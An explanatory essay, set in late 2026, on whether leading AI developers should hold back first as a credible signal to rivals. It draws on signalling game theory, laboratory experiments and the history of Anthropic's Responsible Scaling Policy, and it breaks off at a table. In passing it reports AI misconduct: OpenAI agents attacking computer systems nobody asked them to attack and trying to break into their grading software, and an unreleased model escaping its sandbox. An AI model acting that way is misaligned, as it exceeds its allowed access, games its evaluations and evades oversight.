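# Should leading AI developers restrain themselves first, as a signal to rivals?

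## The AI race and the ways a developer can hold back

In early December 2026, it was an open question whether a leading artificial intelligence (AI) company should slow down before its rivals, in the hope that they would believe the slowdown was real and slow down too. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the delay was real. Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same.

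A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The main American ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes Grok. Each competes with the other American companies and with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The US government could in principle order all the American companies to slow down at once. No American law can make the Chinese companies slow down, and they answer to a government that has its own reasons for wanting capable AI.

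A developer shows *restraint* when it does less, or moves more slowly, than it could in training, using or releasing more capable models. Restraint is *unilateral* when the developer does not wait for any rival to agree. The developer risks losing its *lead*, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei estimates that the American companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to twelve months. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks while its rivals continue, it loses about half that lead.

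### How a model is made

Developers build a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is *pretraining*, in which a computer program learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text and other data. What it learns is stored in its *weights*, a huge set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Later training turns this predictor into something people can use. Much of that training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. At this stage developers also do much of their *alignment* work, which means getting a system to behave as people intend. Staff then use the model inside the company, sometimes well before anyone outside sees it. Finally, the developer releases the model, and customers can use it over the internet or, with some developers, download the weights.

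These stages used to run in sequence, but they now form a loop because a model in internal use helps to build the next one. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code merged into the company's internal repositories as of May 2026, up from a single-digit percentage before early 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, so an outside estimate is more informative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI, as ABC News reported. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement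 for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Amodei said in November that models could not yet do that but might soon, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The partial form already complicates proposals to slow down, because a model can speed up work on the next one even if its developer never releases it to customers.

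### Forms of restraint, stage by stage

A developer can hold back at any point in the loop, and the choice of point decides who has to wait.

| Form of restraint | Stage | Who slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a more capable model | Pretraining and later training | The developer, and in time its customers |
| Training it later | Pretraining and later training | The developer, by up to the length of the delay, and in time its customers |
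| Capping the computing power for research | All training and experiments | The developer; customers may get better service meanwhile |
| Waiting before internal use | Internal use | The developer's research; customers need not wait |
| Withholding release | Release | Only the customers, so long as staff keep using the model |
| Keeping methods secret | Every stage | Neither; it slows rivals who would copy |

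Stopping is the easiest form of restraint to describe. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training. Even this would not halt all progress, because a company can stockpile training data before the pause begins, and its engineers can keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. OpenAI stopped part of its work in August 2026, pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed environment for running a model safely), Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

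Postponement is milder, and harder to interpret because outsiders can't tell a real delay from a convenient gap in the schedule. Anthropic's delay did not affect the models it already sells (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so customers lost nothing at first. Whether Anthropic lost anything depends on what its machines and engineers did in the meantime. One LessWrong reader suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some new models and would spend the six weeks on their later training, as it would have done anyway.

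A cap on research computing avoids that difficulty by limiting the total and letting the developer decide how to use what remains. The AI Futures Project suggests a legal version that would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could relabel ordinary research as safety research, and the forecasters doubt that any regulator could reliably tell the two apart. They would therefore make the company publish nearly everything that comes out of the safety share, so that if it hid capability research there, it would pay for the work and give its competitors the results. Other loopholes, such as having an outside customer generate training data and sell it back, need their own rules.

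Developers can move staff, as well as computing power, away from capabilities work. According to Constantin, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards work.

A *waiting period* is a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable, which directly limits the self-improvement loop. Anthropic has set itself 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90, as BNN Bloomberg noted. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, a wait about twenty times as long as Anthropic's. The more models add to research, the more a waiting period slows a developer, so people who doubt that self-improvement will amount to much have little reason to object. The rule also tends to give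 the public access to new models before the developer's own researchers can use them to build later ones, which reverses the usual order.

Withholding release does the opposite, because customers wait while the staff keep working. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that catch attempts at misuse, and Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. This may well make the world safer from hackers and would-be poisoners. The developer also loses revenue, which would slow its research if the loss lasted long enough. But a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build a better one is still racing, and a rival has good reason to treat a missing product launch as weak evidence that the company has slowed down.

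Secrecy counts as restraint because publishing methods speeds up everyone, although a developer that hides its methods need not slow down at all. Chinese companies gain from American progress by theft and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project therefore expects that slowing the American companies would also slow the Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill from and worse algorithms to steal. The drawback of secrecy is that it also conceals much of the evidence that a developer is holding back.

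### What restraint can achieve

A company that spends longer on security and alignment lowers the risk from its own models, whether or not anyone notices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which he first proposed a slowdown, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. They had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the software that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, so a company that takes more care reduces only its own part of the danger.

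Restraint also gives safety researchers and governments more time. Calls to pause AI go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from such weak models. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

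No single company can delay the frontier by a year or two. A developer that pauses alone can delay it by roughly the length of its lead, which by Amodei's figures is a few months at best among American companies. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops for a year while its nearest rival continues at the same speed. The rival catches up after three months and then moves the frontier forward itself. The other nine months of the pause set the leader back without adding any delay.

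Restraint has a different effect if the rival's pace also changes, and most of the case for going first rests on that possibility. Part of the change would be mechanical, since a company that relies on distilling the leader's models slows down when the leader does, whatever its managers think. The rest depends on what the rival believes. A rival that races because it expects to be overtaken may ease off once it is convinced that the leader has done so, but it may also see an opening and speed up. Restraint can therefore make the race slower or faster, depending on what the rival concludes and what it wants.

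Amodei has long relied on this kind of influence, which he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and competitors copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. In his November essay, he says that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in it. This sounds plausible for practices that help with hiring, but copying a slower pace is different, because the imitator would lose its position. Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) objects to this effect in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's example induces other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he considers the safety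 standard on offer far too low to justify the trade.

Rivals also need not take restraint at face value. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. A competitor could interpret that request as sincere alarm or as a leader's wish to stay ahead.

### Signals, commitments and pacing

A *signal* is an act or statement from which rivals draw conclusions about a developer's intentions. A *commitment* is a promise about what the developer will do later. The two often come together. When Anthropic announced its delay, the weeks it had already lost were a signal. Rivals could infer something about its priorities from them, but the lost weeks did not oblige the company to do anything in February. The 14-day waiting period is a commitment because it covers each future model that advances the frontier,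 but it is a loose one because Amodei calls it an experiment. Developers can also take commitments back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which has set out since 2023 how the company will manage catastrophic risks, once included a promise to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic removed the promise in the third version, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI.

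Restraint can be unconditional, when a developer holds back whatever its rivals do, or conditional on their doing the same. Anthropic's current RSP has elements of both. It lists the protections Anthropic plans to adopt by itself separately from those it recommends for the whole industry, because there are limits to what a single developer can do. According to GovAI, Anthropic also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. That promise depends on what rivals do, but it concerns safeguards, not holding back. A developer making a *conditional commitment* to restraint would go further and promise to hold back if named rivals did so too. One LessWrong commenter, replying to StanislavKrym's post, took Anthropic's position to be close to this, in that the company asks every frontier developer, itself included, to slow down but won't stop alone unless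 it comes to think disaster is inevitable.

Finally, a pause differs from *pacing*, a term that came into use in 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that year called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a company that stops pretraining for six weeks while continuing its other research has paused one activity but only slowed its overall progress.

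In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose another kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes these limits as evolving. Such limits would restrict how far developers go, but developers could still race to reach them.

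## What makes a signal of restraint believable

A developer that means to hold back has good reason to announce it, but so does one that hopes its rivals will hold back while it carries on. Either could publish an essay about the dangers of AI and pledge a pause in much the same words, so a rival learns very little from the announcement. Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*, because an insincere speaker can make them as easily as a sincere one.

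Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* lists commercial competitors among the parties who would benefit from evidence stronger than a developer's word. Competitors want to know that other developers are taking precautions and that they need not cut corners to keep up. An honest developer needs such evidence too, because if nobody believes it is restraining itself, it gives up part of its lead and gets nothing in return. Scholars have studied how to make signals believable for more than sixty years, mostly in relation to job applicants and armies.

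### A price that only one kind of sender will pay

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence asked how employers can identify able applicants when every applicant claims to be able. He argued that education can help them do this even if it doesn't make workers more productive, which he assumed for the sake of argument. If able people find schooling easier, there is some amount of it that only they will think worth completing for a higher wage. Employers couldn't use a degree to identify able applicants if everyone found it equally hard and got the same rise in pay from it.

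The reasoning also works when all senders make the same sacrifice but stand to gain different amounts. Suppose a developer announces restraint and backs it with a sacrifice, such as a delay that loses it customers. If the rival is convinced, it holds back. A trustworthy sender then gains 10 from mutual restraint, while an opportunist gains 8 by continuing to race. If the rival isn't convinced, it keeps racing and the sender gains nothing.

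| Cost of the signal | Trustworthy sender (gains 10) | Opportunist (gains 8) | What the rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sends it and keeps 5 | Sends it and keeps 3 | Nothing |
| 9 | Sends it and keeps 1 | Stays silent, as it would lose 1 | The sender is trustworthy |
| 11 | Stays silent, as it would lose 1 | Stays silent, as it would lose 3 | Nothing, since nobody sends it |

If sending a signal means giving up less than 8, both trustworthy and untrustworthy developers will send it, so the rival learns nothing from it. Between 8 and 10, only the trustworthy developer will send it, and above 10 neither will. Economists call the middle case a *separating equilibrium*, because the two kinds of developer behave differently and so reveal which kind they are. To be believed, the trustworthy developer must therefore give up more than 8 of the 10 it hopes to gain. The rival also has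 to know roughly what each kind of developer stands to gain, and nobody knows that about AI.

If the opportunist instead gains 12, both developers will give up as much as 10, but only the opportunist will give up between 10 and 12. A sacrifice of this kind can therefore no longer identify the honest developer, and a rival who knew the numbers should treat the largest sacrifices as a warning.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reaches the same result for countries. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is restraint in using AI, not in developing it. An aggressive government gains more than a peaceful one from keeping its adversaries calm, because it wants time to become dominant. While it waited, it would therefore match any sacrifice that a peaceful government could bear.

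How well an AI company's sacrifice demonstrates restraint depends on how much the winner takes. If several companies a few months apart end up sharing the market, an opportunist that pretends to be restrained gains a few quarters of higher profits. If recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a permanent one, the opportunist may gain nearly everything, so even a large sacrifice could be worth making. People who expect fast self-improvement therefore have the least reason to take a rival's sacrifice as proof of restraint, even though they have the most reason to want restraint.

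### Making a broken promise expensive

Another economist, Thomas Schelling, had described a way round this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer can sometimes gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. The same tactic can support a promise. If a developer leased all its training computers to customers for a year, it could not easily go back to training, and its rivals would not have to guess at its motives. A promise is a *credible commitment* when others expect the sender to keep it because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the sender.

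In the example, suppose the opportunist would still gain 12 by racing on alone and 5 from mutual restraint. If the penalty for breaking its promise is more than 7, the opportunist does better by keeping it. The trustworthy sender also keeps its promise, so it never incurs the penalty and loses less than it would by making a sacrifice. The rival also no longer needs to know which kind of developer it faces.

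In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) named two ways to make a signal believable, and political scientists still use the names. Leaders are *sinking costs* when they give up something now that they can't recover, as a government does when it mobilises troops. They are *tying hands* when they arrange to lose something later, usually standing with voters, if they go back on a commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon added that leaders do seem to bluff in real crises, and that the model could not explain why. The model also concerns threats, where the danger of tying hands is having to fight a war. A developer that ties its hands to restraint instead risks having to hold back while a rival overtakes it.

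### Four ways to pay

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek split Fearon's distinction in two by asking whether the sender takes a loss now or later, and whether the size of that loss depends on what the sender does afterwards. The answers combine into four mechanisms, two of which Fearon had named. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

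| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, such as accounts of how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

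A company that binds itself with a promise needs somebody who will punish it for breaking that promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it benefited the country. Investors are probably no more likely to punish a company that promised to slow down and then didn't. Employees may be, since so many of them signed the letter in favour of pacing. But the prospect of punishment did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause from the RSP.

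Sunk costs work as a signal without an audience to enforce them. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding back Claude in 2022, and that revenue was gone whatever the company did next. The weakness of this method is that it leaves the sender as free to race as before.

Installment costs come later. Quek's example is a military base abroad, which a government has to build once and then maintain for decades. Some of these costs are inescapable, because closing the base would cost more than keeping it, but others last only as long as the sender chooses to bear them. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period resembles the second kind. It is only an experiment, so rivals have to guess how many times the company will wait.

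Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money at once but recovers some of the value if war comes, because the shelters save lives and limit damage. Building them therefore makes its threat to fight more believable. Patell and Guest apply this idea to restraint by proposing *escrow*, in which a third party holds the sender's assets and returns them only if the sender keeps its promise. An opportunist that expects to gain 12 by breaking its promise would not forfeit a deposit of 13 to do so, while an honest sender gets the whole deposit back and loses only the use of it in the meantime. Unlike damage to a reputation, the loss of a deposit does not depend on others being angry about the broken promise. However, a company that hopes to win the AI race may expect to gain far more than it owns, so it may be unable to put up a large enough deposit.

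Patell and Guest describe two further problems that affect all four mechanisms. In the *power shift* problem, AI itself changes how severe a penalty is. A fine that would ruin a company today might be trivial once its models had made it many times richer. In the *type shift* problem, the sender's intentions change after it has sent an honest signal. A state might get a new government, or its existing one might find dominance more attractive as it comes within reach. Companies can change their chief executives and owners faster than most states change governments, so this problem is, if anything, worse for them.

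A sender could avoid both problems by making betrayal impossible rather than just disadvantageous, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. But nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that did refuse might still help build a successor that would assist in the betrayal.

These difficulties may make it impossible to fully prove restraint to a rival that is sure of the worst, but real rivals are seldom sure. Patell and Guest point out that a government needs much less reassurance if it is unsure whether AI could bring dominance at all, or whether the United States would abuse that dominance. It may also need the reassurance only until it catches up.

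### Building trust in steps

*Reassurance* means persuading a rival that one will not exploit its restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how much reassurance is enough, in the article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He was arguing against offensive realists, scholars who hold that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and so must assume the worst. In his model, each player is either benign or hostile and knows only its own type.

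Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a game played for money, with payoffs that make the model easy to follow. In the AI case, "cooperate" means holding back and "defect" means racing.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
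| Both defect | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | $0 | $0 |

Two benign players are in an *assurance game*, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. Two hostile players are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each gets 33 cents more by racing, whatever the other does. A benign player gains 33 cents by holding back if the other player does too, but loses 33 cents if the other races. In a single round, it should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to do the same.

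Suppose a benign player thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the other player is benign. In a single round it should race, so two benign players who both believe this would race each other needlessly. Kydd's remedy is to add an earlier round with different stakes. Let *s* be the size of the first round's payoffs relative to the second's.

A hostile player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up 33*s* cents. In return, it has a one-in-three chance of fooling a benign player, from whom it can take $1.00 in the second round instead of 33 cents. That chance is worth about 22 cents, so faking pays only if *s* is below two thirds. A benign player who cooperates first gains 33*s* cents one time in three and loses the same amount two times in three, for an average loss of 11*s* cents. In return, it gets a chance of finding a benign partner for the second round, which is also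 worth about 22 cents, so it will cooperate whenever *s* is below 2. When *s* is between two thirds and 2, benign players cooperate and hostile players don't, so each player's first move reveals its type.

Kydd finds that such a range always exists, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The honest player loses less by cooperating than the hostile one does, because it never wanted to exploit anyone. When there is less trust, the first round has to be smaller.

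For a developer, this suggests a first step that would hurt an opportunist but that an honest company could survive if nobody followed. Two weeks without internal use of a new model is probably too small a sacrifice, and a year's pause would let a competitor take the lead. A delay that uses up a noticeable part of the developer's lead comes closer, and it gives up what an opportunist wants. Kydd's model fits less well in two other respects. Its players choose at the same moment, whereas a developer that goes first carries the risk alone. Its players also know that a larger round will follow, whereas one early advantage might settle an AI race. In that case, an opportunist would have no reason to wait for the larger round, and an honest developer might get no chance to use what it had learned.

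### What people do with costly signals in experiments

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired players at random, told them the chance that a partner was benign (a third, a half or two thirds), and varied the first-round stakes from a fifth to double those of the second round. Between the rounds, each player guessed the partner's type and earned 50 cents for guessing right.

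The players' behavior shifted in the direction Kydd's model predicts. When the first-round stakes were lowest, benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated. At the highest stakes they made up nearly 85%, though few players risked cooperating. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes.

Players still cooperated less than theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, two benign players should always cooperate in the second round. In the laboratory, their cooperation rate peaked at just over 40% across all levels of trust, and at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Many players reduced their expected earnings by defecting. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player who cooperated at the start could expect 91 cents, compared with 65 cents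 for one who defected. Where cooperation was the better choice, players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

Executives and officials may reason better than students playing for a dollar, but the students knew the payoffs and the exact odds, and Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. AI companies have neither advantage, so a developer that restrains itself first in good faith should expect a fair chance of failure even if its rival also means well.

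In another set of experiments, receivers gave costly signals no extra weight. Quek (2016), *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play a game in which a sender could back a threat by paying a sunk cost. Quek set the price so that, in theory, only resolved senders would pay it. Senders randomly assigned to be resolved did pay more often, but receivers were no more likely to give way to a threat the sender had paid for than to a free one. Among receivers of a free threat, 51% gave way in the online version and 56% in the laboratory at MIT. A developer that expects its sacrifices to impress rivals may be making the same mistake as these senders.

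Quek's later study compared the four mechanisms. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read online about a country that threatens war over territory. Each read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
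|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the mechanisms, a threat with a small cost was no more believable than a free one. Only with reducible costs did each increase in cost make the threat more believable, perhaps because readers could see that the country would get its money back by keeping its word. Threats with high installment costs were not clearly more believable than free ones, so people seem to discount costs that the sender has yet to pay.

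These numbers deserve some caution because the four groups' average ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45 even at a cost of 0, when all of them were reading about the same empty threat. For every mechanism except reducible costs, differences in wording therefore seem to have changed ratings more than the full cost did. The study was also about threats, and a promise to hold back may be harder to believe. In *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans, people took mobilising a small part of an army as good evidence of hostility, but they did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory.

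People can also trust too readily. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), recipients relied more often on promises that had taken the sender more effort, although those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. The recipients did this even though, when Bradley asked them directly, they did not believe that promises that took more effort were more reliable.

### Weakness, publicity or force

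In the separating example, the rival only has to decide whether the sender is honest or an opportunist. A real act of restraint usually has other possible explanations. A signal that requires a large sacrifice is good evidence of intentions only if a developer with different motives would have found the sacrifice too great, and some developers would give up little by pausing.

A developer whose training run has failed or whose chips have arrived late can call the resulting gap a pause and lose nothing by it. A rival that suspects this will think the developer is weaker than it looked, and may well speed up. A LessWrong reader raised a mild version of this doubt by wondering whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural break in its schedule.

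A company may also withhold a model for publicity, since calling it too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) quoted a specialist who called the company's warnings "pure hype", and an industry source worried that Anthropic had set a precedent for the whole sector. Anthropic supported its warnings with evidence, reporting that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of the worst kind, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But a model can be dangerous and withholding it can still be good marketing, so competitors cannot tell from the repaired flaws which of these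 reasons led Anthropic to hold back.

A company may also hold back because someone has forced it to. The White House imposed its own restrictions on Mythos and a related model, Fable, and later lifted them. While a government restricts a model, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the developer's caution is voluntary, and a rival that doesn't answer to that government has little reason to reciprocate.

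A developer can rule out some of these explanations by holding back when it is visibly ahead, well supplied and free to continue. But this is also when its restraint looks most like an attempt to keep its lead, as Karpf observed of Anthropic's request to the industry.

Much then depends on who is judging the signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, asked members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to judge how believable costly threats were. Both sunk costs and tied hands made the threats more convincing on average. But how far members believed them varied widely with their general outlook on foreign policy, and not with their military or political experience. If executives are similar, the same six-week delay could convince the head of one rival company but not the head of another.

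## Promises AI companies have made and how firmly they were bound

A company cannot take back a delay that has already happened, but it can break a promise, and it may have good reason to by the time the promise falls due, even if it was sincere at the start. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. The best plan to announce today will not be the best one to carry out later, and other people can see that in advance. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a government that wants to keep people from living on a flood plain. The government should announce that it will never build dams there, but once people have built houses on the plain, protecting them becomes the better policy. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

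A promise to pause AI development can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer immediately gains 3 units of value in recruits and goodwill by making the promise, and sees a one-in-five chance that it will later have to pause and lose 10. Its average loss is 2, so the promise is worth making, and the developer may fully intend to keep it. But if the time to pause comes, the developer already has its 3. It would lose 10 by pausing and, say, 4 in reputation by breaking the promise, so it breaks the promise. A rival can work this out on the day the promise is made. To be believed, the developer would have to bind itself so firmly that it would lose more than 10 by breaking the promise. That gets harder as the company grows and has more to lose from a pause.

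A company behaves well if it breaks a promise because keeping it has become harmful in ways nobody foresaw, and explains why. But an opportunist would give the same explanation, so a rival deciding how far to trust a promise has to ask what would happen to the company if it broke that promise.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a well-documented case, because the company has published all nine versions and a log of the changes. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what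 they would involve. According to GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without enough protection.

Anthropic could always revise the policy that contained its pledge, as one of its employees pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The employee conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

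Anthropic made smaller changes to the policy before it changed the pledge. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders, and it activated ASL-3 for the first time that month. Anthropic published a reason for each change. Still, an observer could have learned from the change to the testing interval that the company might rewrite a requirement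 it struggled to meet.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's more demanding thresholds, the ability to automate AI research, but added that it was finding this ability increasingly difficult to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own, but would not have automatically led to a pause. On 24 February, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge.

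In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had passed a threshold, and more powerful models had appeared before studies that might settle the matter were finished. Second, governments had done little about AI safety and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

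Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

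These reasons differ in strength. Anthropic learned that its tests were ambiguous only by trying them, and a company should be able to act on such a lesson. But ambiguous tests and unattainable security are reasons to redefine thresholds and safeguards, not to stop promising to pause when safeguards fall short. Only the argument about rivals explains dropping that promise, and Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023, when it also had competitors. The company conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause alone while others continued. It withdrew the promise because it could foresee not wanting to keep it, a case of time inconsistency that requires no dishonesty.

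A critic on LessWrong objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy had no gate before release: "You can just release things." The critic also said that Anthropic was taking back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models, and that its remaining commitments would hold only until it changed its mind again. The point about the gate is mostly right. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report. But apart from a few situations that depend on competitors, no level of risk obliges any of them to refuse.

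The complaint about changed minds matters more for signalling. Anthropic had hoped its pledge would influence other people, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anyone who copied the policy or joined the company because of the pledge had relied on something Anthropic could withdraw without owing them anything, so the next promise is likely to influence them less.

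Anthropic's best defence is that it revised the policy openly. That is plainly better than reinterpreting its thresholds in private while keeping the reassuring words, which would have left rivals and officials planning around a pledge the company no longer followed. But Anthropic could have bound itself more firmly and been just as open. The board can change the RSP after consulting the trust, and Anthropic has to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no warning. If the company had promised six months' notice of any weakening, rivals could have relied on each version for at least that long.

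Anthropic still showed some restraint after its pledge ended. Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it announced the six-week delay. Rivals had seen no pause during the years when Anthropic promised one under certain conditions. Amodei described the delay and the company's other new measures as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise over time. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the RSP as current, and that version contains no waiting period for new models.

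### What Anthropic now promises about its competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) contains three promises in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Their wording has not changed since version 3.0.

| Situation | Conditions | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
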